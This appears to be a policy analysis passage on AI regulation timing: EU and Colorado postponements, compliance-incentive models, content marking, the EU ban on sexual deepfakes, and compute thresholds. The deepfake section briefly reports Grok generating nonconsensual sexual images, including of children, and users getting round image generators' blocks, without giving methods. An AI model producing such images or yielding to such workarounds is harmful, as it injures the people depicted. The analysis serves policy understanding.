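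Even without the lawsuit, enforcement might have been limited. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the extra work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing staff can also bring cases, but the budget doesn't suggest that legislators expected many.

### When it pays to prepare for a date that may move

A simple model shows why postponement and repeal affect firms differently. Suppose preparing now costs a firm 100, in arbitrary units. If the date holds, being unready costs 300, including rushed work, lost sales and possible penalties. If lawmakers postpone the date, a firm that waited still has to do the work later, at a cost equivalent to 90 today.

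Let *p* be the chance that the date holds. Preparing costs 100 whatever happens, while waiting costs an average of

300*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 + 210*p*.

Preparing is cheaper when 90 + 210*p* is more than 100, which is true when *p* is more than 10/210, or about 5%. So a firm that is 90% sure of a postponement should still prepare, because waiting would probably save it 10 but would risk losing 200.

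If the alternative is repeal, a firm that waits never has to do the work once the rules are repealed, so waiting costs an average of 300*p*. Preparing then pays only if *p* exceeds one third. A firm that sees a 20% chance of the date holding should prepare if the alternative is postponement and wait if the alternative is repeal.

Colorado's replacement falls between the two, because some early work is still useful. If preparing now costs *c*, being unready costs *u*, and early preparation saves later work worth *s* when the date doesn't hold, the threshold is

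*p* = (*c* − *s*) / (*u* − *s*).

| What happens if the date doesn't hold | Later work saved (*s*) | Prepare if the chance that the date holds exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement with the same duties | 90 | 5% |
| Replacement that reuses some early work | 30 | 26% |
| Full repeal | 0 | 33% |

Missing standards raise the threshold because a firm may have to redo part of its work once the standards are published. If this raises *c* from 100 to 130, preparing for a date that may be postponed is worthwhile only if the probability that the date holds is above 19%. Weak enforcement also raises the threshold, by lowering *u*, the cost of being unready. If a pause like Colorado's cuts *u* from 300 to 120, the threshold rises to 33% when the rule may be postponed and 83% when it may be repealed.

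The numbers are invented, and real firms can prepare in stages. A company might list its AI systems now, which is cheap and useful under almost any law, and wait to finalize the wording of its customer notices until the rules are published. Based on the model, it seems best to do the most reusable work first, however likely the date is to change.

### How expecting a delay can cause one

So far, the chance that the date holds hasn't depended on what firms do. Suppose instead that a regulator will hold the date only if at least 60 of 100 firms are ready, because it doesn't want to punish most of an industry or force useful products off the market. Each firm then has to guess how many others will be ready.

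If each firm expects the others to prepare, it expects the date to hold and prepares too. The regulator sees that firms are ready and keeps the date. If each firm expects the others to wait, it expects a postponement and waits, which saves it 10. The regulator then finds too few firms ready and postpones the date. Both outcomes are equilibria, as in the stag hunt between two firms considering a costly safeguard.

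The harmful equilibrium is fragile if everyone expects the same duties to return later. Firms wait only if they are about 95% sure that the date will move, so the regulator needs to create only a little doubt. A possible repeal makes the problem much worse. Suppose that 40 of the 100 firms could reuse nearly all their work and would prepare if they saw at least a 5% chance that the date will hold, while the other 60 could reuse less and would need at least a 26% chance. If all of them put the chance at 20%, only 40 prepare, and the regulator moves the date. At 30%, all 100 prepare, and the date holds.

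A postponement can also make the next date less credible. If firms lower their estimate from 30% to 20% after seeing one date move, the next date in this example is postponed too. A regulator could avoid this by committing to a date regardless of how many firms are ready, but this works only if firms believe the commitment. It could also keep the date and be lenient only with firms that can show they tried to comply, which would still give firms a reason to start work.

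### Comparing the model with what happened

Neither case clearly shows firms causing a delay by expecting one. The reasons given in the Omnibus are mostly late standards, guidance and authorities. A regulator that moves a date because its own work is late may do so regardless of how many firms are ready. Firms could have caused the delay only indirectly, for example by holding up work on the standards. In Colorado, the first postponement followed a failed negotiation over what the law should say.

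The model does fit the difference in the value of early work between the European Union and Colorado. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* (2026) advises organisations that prepared for the 2024 law to check whether their programmes need updating. Jones Walker is blunter about programmes built around impact assessments, which the new law doesn't require. But it recommends keeping the testing and risk-management work, which it still considers good governance. Both firms are evidently writing for companies that did prepare, but they don't say how many did. Law firms also have a commercial reason to encourage compliance work.

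Companies' statements about their readiness need similar caution. If a regulator is more likely to move the date when firms are unready, firms that want a delay have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about Colorado's short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their complaint is credible because the detailed rules did arrive late, but it doesn't show how much work their members had done.

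A readiness survey would be more useful, especially if the same firms answered it before and after an announced delay. In the EU, researchers could compare answers from before 19 November 2025 with answers from early 2026, when the old date was still law but firms had good reason to expect a new one. If expecting a delay affects how firms prepare, preparation should have slowed during those months, mainly for work that depended on the missing standards. Firms not covered by the EU's high-risk rules could serve as a comparison group.

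The survey would have to ask firms how likely they thought a delay was, as well as what they had done to prepare, because the share of firms that were ready wouldn't show why the others weren't. A firm may be unready because it expects a delay, doesn't know that the law covers it, or hasn't got round to the work. Most of the open-source projects in Kim's study missed shutdowns that went ahead on schedule, so many people are unprepared even when a date doesn't change.

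### Whether the postponements were justified

The EU had a good case for some delay. Without standards, two careful providers could spend a lot of money and reach different conclusions about what the Act required, and national authorities could disagree with both. Small firms would have struggled most to pay for work that they might have to repeat. Keeping the original date could also have led some providers to withdraw useful systems until they knew how to comply.

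The case for postponement is weaker for duties that don't depend on a standard. A provider can keep records and identify obvious risks without one. An employer in Colorado didn't need detailed rules to notify applicants that software helps rank them. Legislators could have let the simplest duties begin on the original date and postponed the rest, but in both places they postponed the main duties together.

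The delays disadvantage the people whom the systems assess. An applicant rejected by a high-risk system in the EU may have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's safeguards, and longer still if the system qualifies for the exemption for existing systems. In Colorado, the latest effective date is 11 months after the first, and the protection is narrower. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the change as a move from broad governance duties to transparency, record-keeping and human review. Luitel defends the remaining rights as the ones an ordinary person can use.

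These people still have some protection in the meantime. Colorado's new law confirms that using automated technology is no defence against a discrimination claim, and EU data protection law continues to apply. But delaying a duty to notify people also makes their existing rights harder to use, because someone who doesn't know that software scored their application may never suspect discrimination, let alone prove it.

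Postponement also penalises firms that prepared early. In the model, an early firm ends up 10 worse off than one that waited if the date moves, 70 worse off if the rules are replaced but some of its work can be reused, and 100 worse off after a full repeal. Colorado's 2024 law would also have given companies a defence against the attorney general if they followed a recognised risk-management framework and found and fixed their own violations, but the new law dropped that defence. Legislators could have kept some version of it for companies that had already done the work, so that firms would risk less by preparing early for the next date.

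Crenshaw's proposal to count the compliance period from the publication of the final rules would protect companies if the rules were late again. With rules adopted in November 2026, companies would have had until at least late November 2027 to comply. But without a final deadline, each month of delay in writing the rules would postpone people's rights by a month, and opponents of the law would benefit from prolonging the process. The Commission's original plan for the EU handled this problem better because it combined a minimum period after the standards with a final deadline.

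## The EU's 2 December 2026 date for content marking and the ban on intimate deepfakes

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the EU's high-risk rules by a year or more, but it set a much nearer date, 2 December 2026, for two other changes. Providers of older generative systems had until then to start marking their output as artificial. A ban also took effect that day on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. Providers had had final guidance on marking for more than four months. For the ban, they had only draft guidance, which the European Commission published around the day the ban took effect.

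### Why older generators had four more months

The European Union justifies the grace period for marking in the Omnibus's recitals as a way to let providers adapt "without disrupting the market". The developer of a new image generator can add marking before launch, and delay the launch if it isn't ready. A provider that already has millions of users has to change a running service, and if it misses the date, it must either break the law or stop serving the EU.

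The grace period gave firms little reason to launch early. The exemption ended on a fixed date, so a generator launched in July rather than August gained at most four months of exemption. But most older high-risk systems stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which makes an early launch much more valuable.

The exemption covers "systems" that were on the market before 2 August, but its text doesn't specify whether a service that switched to a new model in September still counted as an old system. Providers often make such switches without changing the service's name, as OpenAI has done repeatedly with ChatGPT. A cautious provider would have marked the new model's output from the start.

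The extra time applied only to machine-readable marking. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that since 2 August, chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to an AI unless that is obvious, and businesses that publish deepfakes have had to label them visibly. Businesses must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has properly reviewed it, which means checking more than spelling and grammar.

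### What people saw between August and December

For four months, whether a picture carried a mark could depend on when its generator was released. The older systems included the most popular assistants and image editors, according to OKdiario's *El día 2 la UE prohíbe las apps que desnudan con IA* (2026). Someone who made two similar pictures in September, one with an old generator and one with a new one, might have had a mark only in the second. Both would have looked equally real because the marks are meant to be read by software.

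OKdiario explains that the mark usually sits in a file's metadata or in an invisible watermark. A visible stamp therefore did not appear on everyone's pictures on 3 December. Social networks and search engines can read the mark and warn their users, but each service decides whether and how to do so.

Wider marking also makes a missing mark more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of every 1,000 pictures on a site are AI-generated. If 70% of those carry a mark that the site can read, 120 AI pictures and all 600 real ones have no readable mark, so one in six unmarked pictures is AI-generated. If 95% carry a readable mark, only 20 of the 620 unmarked pictures are AI-generated, or about 3%. A few popular generators that don't mark their pictures can therefore make it much harder to trust an unmarked picture.

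Older pictures will prolong this problem for years because providers don't have to mark content made before 2 August, and old generators could lawfully produce unmarked content until December.

### How providers can mark their output

The AI Act doesn't prescribe a method for marking content. Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026) cites Poland's digital ministry, which lists provenance metadata, digital watermarks and other technical mechanisms as options. Authorities consider cost and technical limits when judging whether a method is good enough.

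Provenance metadata is a record, stored with the file, of how someone made or edited it. It can hold a lot of detail, but a screenshot doesn't keep it, and a website may strip it during upload. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound. It is more likely to survive copying, but it carries less information, and other firms need a suitable detector to find it. According to Hamit, Google is developing its marking around both approaches, using SynthID, its own watermarking technology, and Content Credentials, an industry format for provenance records.

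Text is harder to mark, because there are no pixels to alter. In a simple text watermark, software divides the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into two halves and nudges the model towards one of them. A detector with access to the division rule then counts how many tokens come from the favoured half. Suppose marked text takes 60% of its tokens from the favoured half, while ordinary text takes 50%. A typical marked passage of 50 tokens has 30 favoured ones, but about 10% of ordinary passages of that length have at least that many by chance. At 200 tokens, a typical marked passage has 120, and only about 0.3% of ordinary passages reach that number.

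This helps to explain why the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, a voluntary guide to meeting the duty, exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens from watermarking. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide by the law firm William Fry, stresses that the Act itself has no exception based on length. A provider that hasn't signed the code may therefore have to justify leaving short answers unmarked.

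Some output is exempt from marking under the Act or the Commission's guidance. A tool that only corrects spelling or brightens a photo doesn't have to mark the result, because it doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. Geekweek also mentions exclusions for source code and for communication purely between computer systems.

### The ban and the test for general tools

Nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude, had been spreading for years before the EU banned them. But according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), the most public attention came from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. At the start of 2026, people used it to make huge numbers of sexual deepfakes of people who hadn't consented, including children. Spain then proposed a ban, and the European Parliament added it to the Omnibus.

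Because Grok is a general chatbot, a ban limited to purpose-built nudification apps would not have covered it. The new Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or sound depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material.

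A provider may not offer a system in the EU if producing such material is its intended purpose. Any other system is illegal to offer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, and a user can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider sees or hears about.

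In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called the result an "outright ban" on nudification apps. That description is fair for purpose-built apps, but a general image generator can remain legal even though it can produce the same pictures.

The recitals list possible safeguards, such as removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, and watching for abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of use alone, since the recitals list usage restrictions as only one of several safeguards.

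Neither the article nor the recitals set an acceptable failure rate. Suppose that users of a large service make 100,000 attempts a day to undress someone in a picture, and its safeguards stop 99.9% of them. The service would still produce 100 illegal pictures a day. The text would give some support both to a provider who argued that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood of such pictures and to a victim who argued that safeguards with 100 failures a day don't reliably prevent them.

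The same uncertainty affects well-known companies. OpenAI and Google block requests for nude or sexual pictures of a person, but Köver notes that users can get round the blocks. A workaround doesn't automatically make a system illegal, but the provider has to take it into account if it is foreseeable and needs no significant technical modification. The provider also has to respond to workarounds that people report, so a firm that fixes one quickly will have a much better defence than one that leaves it open for months.

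Open models are harder to correct because people can download them, run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, warned against holding the developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse, arguing that this would hinder research and strengthen the largest companies. The legislators partly accepted this argument. Anyone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified system, and the original developer has to take only those corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the model. But a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so safeguards added in December will do little about older versions.

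### What the ban leaves out

The ban on intimate deepfakes doesn't cover all degrading pictures. According to the recitals, it excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. A tool that makes a picture of a colleague in underwear without her consent may therefore remain legal under this provision, although other laws may protect her. The ban also excludes cartoonish or physically impossible depictions, and changes to an existing intimate picture that don't make it more revealing or explicit.

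A system intended for nude pictures can still be legal if the people shown have consented. Under the recitals, its provider should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A box that the uploader ticks on someone else's behalf would be weak evidence of consent. The ban on child sexual abuse material has narrow exceptions, such as for police investigations and for testing whether a system's safeguards work.

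Organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers, break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. These duties don't apply to people who use a system purely for personal reasons, so a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo is mainly a matter for national criminal law. Rules on this will become more uniform across the EU in 2027, when a directive on violence against women takes full effect. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) quotes a passage from the directive that applies when someone makes the material accessible to the public, so that passage may not cover a picture that its maker keeps private.

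### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking the new ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For breaking the marking duty, it is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure normally applies, but small and medium-sized firms get the lower one. The Omnibus also created a category of "small mid-cap" firms, which have outgrown that group. According to William Fry, they get the lower figure for marking but not for the ban. The table applies these rules to three imaginary firms.

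| Firm | Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine for missing marks | Maximum fine for breaking the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized | €10 million | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €35 million |
| Large | €10 billion | €300 million | €700 million |

A small nudification business could be fined at most 7% of its turnover, which may be less than it earns from the app. Forcing it off the EU market would matter more, but its operators may be hard to find or outside the EU.

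The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the ban and the marking duty for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms or search engines. It is therefore responsible for a chatbot such as Grok. National authorities enforce the rules for most other systems, usually including independent apps built on another company's model.

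In June, national authorities still looked unprepared to enforce the rules. One national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press, in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, that the practical arrangements were not fully defined and it was too early to know the procedures for December. Some countries have since made progress. Germany gave enforcement to its Federal Network Agency, which Köver says has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. Ireland has named 15 supervisory authorities and a central office to coordinate them.

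### What a provider could know on the day

The Commission prepared firms for the marking duty much better than for the ban. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* describes its consultation on the marking duty. The Commission finished the transparency guidelines on 20 July, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026). The code of practice was final on 10 June, and the first list of signatories came out shortly before 2 August. The Brussels Times (2026) reported on draft guidelines for the new bans when the bans began to apply.

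| Guidance | Date it served | When it arrived | Time before the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice on marking and labelling | 2 August for new systems, 2 December for older ones | Final on 10 June 2026 | 53 days for new systems, 175 for older ones |
| Guidelines on the transparency duties | 2 August for new systems, 2 December for older ones | Final on 20 July 2026 | 13 days for new systems, 135 for older ones |
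| Guidelines on the new bans | 2 December | Draft reported on 2 December 2026, open for comment until 8 January 2027 | None |

The grace period made the biggest difference to how useful the transparency guidelines were. A firm launching a generator on 2 August had 13 days to compare its design with the final text, while the provider of an older system had four and a half months.

Firms also had less notice of the ban than of the marking duty, which had been in the AI Act since 2024. The December date for the ban was public by 16 June, when the Parliament voted on it. That gave providers at least 169 days' notice, or 131 days from the law's publication on 24 July. Operators of apps built for nudification didn't need guidelines to know they had to stop offering them, but providers of general image generators knew which kinds of safeguard to consider without knowing how well those safeguards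 had to work.

The Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before the two new bans. The new draft will supplement them, according to Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026). Providers can use the draft now, but it may change after the consultation, and they have to comply with the bans in the meantime. On 3 December, William Fry was still directing readers to the recitals as an important source on how the safeguards test should work.

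Late guidance may lead firms to block too much, because letting illegal pictures through risks a large fine, while also refusing medical images or artistic nudes mostly risks annoying customers. Final guidelines could reduce this by giving examples of adequate safeguards. Until then, a provider's best protection is probably to keep records of its tests, the workarounds people report and how quickly it fixes them.

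There was still a good argument for not waiting, because more sexual deepfakes would be made during the extra months of notice, and a better-prepared industry does nothing for the people harmed by them. The recitals give a reason for the grace period for marking but not for delaying the ban until December. Closing a purpose-built nudification app takes far less work than building and testing safeguards for a general chatbot, so the legislators could have banned those apps as soon as the Omnibus entered into force in July and kept the December date for general tools.

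### The Commission's first requests

On 2 December, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. It wanted to know whether the companies had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) lists the Meta services as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta AI.

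The Commission sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the new ban. That law requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Seck and Maier explain that it can help with sexual deepfakes only when people share them on online platforms, so it can't reach every tool that makes them. But app stores are often the main way people find nudification apps, and the Commission can more easily question two app stores than trace hundreds of small operators.

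Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos* makes clear that a request for information isn't a finding that a company has broken the law. The request is also weak evidence that the December date changed much by itself, because the Commission had already questioned Apple's and Google's app stores about nudification apps in October 2025, according to hirado.hu's *Az Európai Bizottság vizsgálja a kiskorúak védelmére vonatkozó szabályok betartását* (2025). The ban does strengthen the Commission's position, because a store can no longer claim that an app built for nudification is a lawful product that some people misuse.

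### Signing, marking and detecting

*EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the first list of signatories to the code of practice had more than 180 organisations. That number is a poor measure of how many generators mark their output. The code has one part for providers, who mark content, and another for deployers, who label deepfakes and some text, so a signatory may not run a generator. A provider can also sign before its marking works, and providers that haven't signed may still mark all their output.

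The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that firms using other methods must show that these meet the Act's requirements. Under the Omnibus's recitals, unlike harmonised standards, such codes don't create a presumption of conformity, so an authority can still check whether a signatory's pictures carry marks.

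A generator can mark every picture correctly and still leave viewers uninformed if another company's platform doesn't look for the mark. Meta adds an "AI Info" label on Facebook and Instagram when it detects a standard signal or when a user discloses that content is artificial. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, but that total combines creators' own disclosures with detection systems, Content Credentials and invisible watermarks, so it doesn't show how many of them carried a generator's mark. Google, which signed the code, has warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

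Researchers can audit marking directly by collecting output from a fixed list of generators, looking for marks in the original files, and checking again after ordinary uploads, crops and compression. They would need to report images, sound and text separately, because a provider may mark images more reliably than text. Any audit from before 2 August 2026, or before 2 December 2026 for older generators, is only a baseline, because providers did not yet have to comply.

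Repeating the same audit could help isolate the effect of the deadline. If marking rose sharply around 2 December among generators launched before August, but not among newer ones that already had to mark, the end of the grace period would be the most likely reason. By 4 December, the duty had applied to older systems for only two days, which is too short to judge compliance, because a missing mark might mean the provider had ignored the law or that its update was a few days late.

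Enforcement will take longer still. If a national authority asked the AI Office on 2 December 2026 to act against a system the office supervises, the office would have until 2 April 2027 to reply whether it intended to. The office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends.

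## Rules tied to a compute threshold and a cut-off date

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider's obligations and deadlines depend on how much computation it used to train a model and when it first offered that model in the EU. Rules like these give firms reasons to bring a launch forward, leave an old system unimproved or keep a training run small. Developers of the largest models have shown little sign so far of doing any of this. The EU's exemption for older high-risk systems is more worrying, because it mostly has no end date and a firm can lose it by improving its product.

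### Three dates for general-purpose models

Every provider must document its model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most capable models, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

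Providers had a year's notice of these duties, but the guidance came only in the final month. According to the news site Arab48, the EU published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties applied. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) followed on 18 July.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now fine providers, demand information, test models and order a provider to withdraw one. In its *General FAQ*, it had promised that during the first year it would treat firms that signed the code as acting in good faith, even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment.

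Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider that launched a model on 1 August 2025 therefore has two more years to comply than one that launched a model the next day. The European Commission doesn't expect providers to retrain these models where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

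### The day a training run crosses the threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its provider has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Since firms reserve computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. They may therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins.

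One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips (*N*), the training time in seconds (*L*), each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (*H*) and the average share of that speed the chips achieve (*U*):

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*.

Suppose a company plans to train a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together, the chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 3.46 × 10^23 per day. The run reaches 10^25 FLOP after 28.9 days and ends at about 3.1 × 10^25. If the company finishes its estimate on 1 February 2027 and starts training at midnight on 1 March, its timetable looks like this.

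| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The company learns that the planned run will cross the threshold |
| 15 February | Notification is due |
| 1 March | Training starts |
| 29 March, late evening | The run crosses 10^25 FLOP |
| 12 April | Notification would be due if the company couldn't have foreseen the crossing |
| 29 May | Training ends |

A company that waited for the crossing to start its two weeks would notify the Commission eight weeks late.

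A 25-day run on the same chips would use about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be as high as 1.1 × 10^25, which is above it. If the company also used five days of the same computing capacity to generate private training data, the total would be about 1.04 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. Training after release counts too, so the company has to keep tracking its total.

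A provider whose model crosses the threshold has to report it, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

### California and New York

California and New York set a higher threshold than the EU and also consider company size. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The table compares their main duties with the EU's duties for models with systemic risk.

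| | European Union | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No minimum | Annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Effective date | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main triggers | Crossing the threshold, or learning that a model will cross it | Becoming a large frontier developer, and releasing a new or substantially modified model | Broadly the same as California |
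| Older models | Until 2 August 2027 | No separate grace period | No separate grace period |

At the same speed, the training run in the example would take 289 days to cross the American threshold, or 29 days with 100,000 chips instead of 10,000. A company can therefore be required to notify the Commission about a model that neither state's law covers.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, even if it releases nothing new that year. The developer must also publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A model released in December 2025 needed no such report, so the law in effect exempts existing models from this requirement. But launching early gave a company only a small advantage, because it still had to follow its framework and report serious safety incidents.

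### Launching early to gain an exemption

If developers had badly wanted the EU's two extra years, they would probably have hurried to release models before 2 August 2025. The table shows major releases within about three and a half weeks of that date.

| Release date in 2025 | Developer and model | Days from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | xAI, Grok 4 | 24 before |
| 11 July | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | 22 before |
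| 28 July | Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | 5 before |
| 1 August | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 before |
| 5 August | OpenAI, gpt-oss | 3 after |
| 5 August | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 after |
| 7 August | OpenAI, GPT-5 | 5 after |
| 21 August | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 after |

These dates don't suggest that developers rushed to release models before the cut-off. Three of the most prominent releases came in the week after it, though launching slightly earlier might have given them two more years to comply. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's API shutdown for 11 December 2026, almost eight months before older models have to comply, so if GPT-5 had launched before the cut-off, it could have been available in the API for its entire run without having to meet the duties.

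Release dates are still weak evidence, because a new name doesn't always mean a legally new model. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the initial training on a broad body of data) as one model, before and after release. The law firm Orrick interprets this to mean that the original provider's later work never creates a new model (*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). If Claude Opus 4.1 came from the same pre-training run as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it would keep the older model's deadline regardless of when it was released. Deep Think likewise belonged to a model family that was already on sale, so Google had little to gain by launching it on 1 August.

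Developers also had other reasons not to hurry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, so they had publicly accepted many of the same duties. Launching a model before it is ready can hurt a developer more than avoiding the paperwork helps, and a developer can't finish a long training run two months early to beat a deadline. No one could detect a shift of a few days for one or two models, because there were so few releases and no comparable group of developers outside the EU's reach.

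Truck buyers have responded much more clearly to a cut-off. Stricter US pollution standards made new heavy trucks more expensive from 2007, while older trucks could stay on the road. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that sales rose in the months before the standards took effect and fell by a similar amount afterwards, because buyers had brought purchases forward. Ward's, which tracks vehicle sales, counted about 284,000 US sales of the heaviest class of truck in 2006 and 151,000 in 2007, although a weaker freight market explains part of that fall.

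A truck buyer could avoid the new standards for the life of the vehicle by ordering an existing design a few months early. A developer of a general-purpose model could delay compliance by two years at most, and only if the model was nearly finished. The comparison with trucks fits the EU's high-risk rules better, because an exempt system can stay exempt indefinitely if its design doesn't change much.

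That exemption is in one respect more generous than the one for trucks. A truck was exempt only if it was built before the standards applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider of a high-risk system needs to have lawfully sold only one unit before the duties begin. It can then keep selling the same type and model. A firm that sold one copy of a CV-screening product on 1 December 2027 could sell another thousand identical copies after the duties began the next day.

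The Omnibus also moved both the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems and the cut-off date from August 2026 to December 2027. A system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original Act, but can now qualify for the exemption. The delay could therefore affect job applicants for much longer than the 16-month postponement. Companies may rush to launch systems before December 2027, particularly simple products that are nearly ready, but it's too early to measure any such rush.

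### Leaving an old system alone to keep an exemption

An exemption that ends when a firm changes its system can discourage the firm from making the system safer. Article 111(2) exempts older high-risk systems until their designs undergo "significant changes". After such a change, the provider must meet all the high-risk duties, including the assessment that normally comes before a sale.

Suppose a company sells an exempt tool that ranks job applicants. An update would reduce unfair rejections and bring the company 40 units of extra profit, but it would also end the exemption and force the company to spend 60 units on compliance. The company would lose 20 units by updating, so it keeps the old version, even if the update is worth 100 units to applicants.

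With a fixed end date, the company would have to spend the 60 anyway. Updating early would bring some of that spending forward, but it wouldn't create a cost the company could otherwise avoid. Article 111(3) sets a fixed deadline of 2 August 2027 for general-purpose models, whether or not the provider changes them. On the Commission's reading, a provider can retrain an older model to refuse dangerous requests and keep the same deadline.

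The EU requires high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits offices, to comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed them. A private employer could keep using an unchanged CV-screening tool for years after that.

Only a significant change would end the exemption. The Act's recitals equate this with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider hadn't planned for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Fixing a minor bug shouldn't qualify, but retraining the model that ranks the applicants or replacing it with another company's model might. A provider that can't tell whether an improvement qualifies has a reason to postpone it.

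A small firm may build its CV-screening tool on a model it accesses through an API, then have to replace the model when its developer retires it. If a regulator considered the replacement a significant change, the tool's exemption would end on a date the developer had chosen. If the model were Anthropic's, the firm could have as little as 60 days to switch models and meet the high-risk duties. Most of the open-source projects in Kim's study missed their shutdown dates even though they only had to replace the model.

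Nobody can measure this effect for high-risk systems yet because the cut-off dates haven't passed. After December 2027, researchers could compare how often firms substantially update exempt systems and similar systems that already have to comply. A lower rate among exempt systems would be consistent with the incentive, but firms also update older products less often for ordinary commercial reasons. Interviews about specific updates that firms postponed would help distinguish between these explanations.

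Legislators could reduce the problem by letting providers make safety improvements without losing the exemption. But a provider could then describe a major redesign as a safety improvement, so regulators would have to examine each claim. A fixed end date for the exemption is easier to apply and ensures that people affected by old systems eventually get the same protection as everyone else.

### Staying below the threshold or splitting the computation

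A company can't avoid the EU threshold by splitting training into stages, because the European Commission counts the total. Two stages of 6 × 10^24 FLOP add up to 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. If a company combines separately trained models, the computation used for all of them counts. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps only the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

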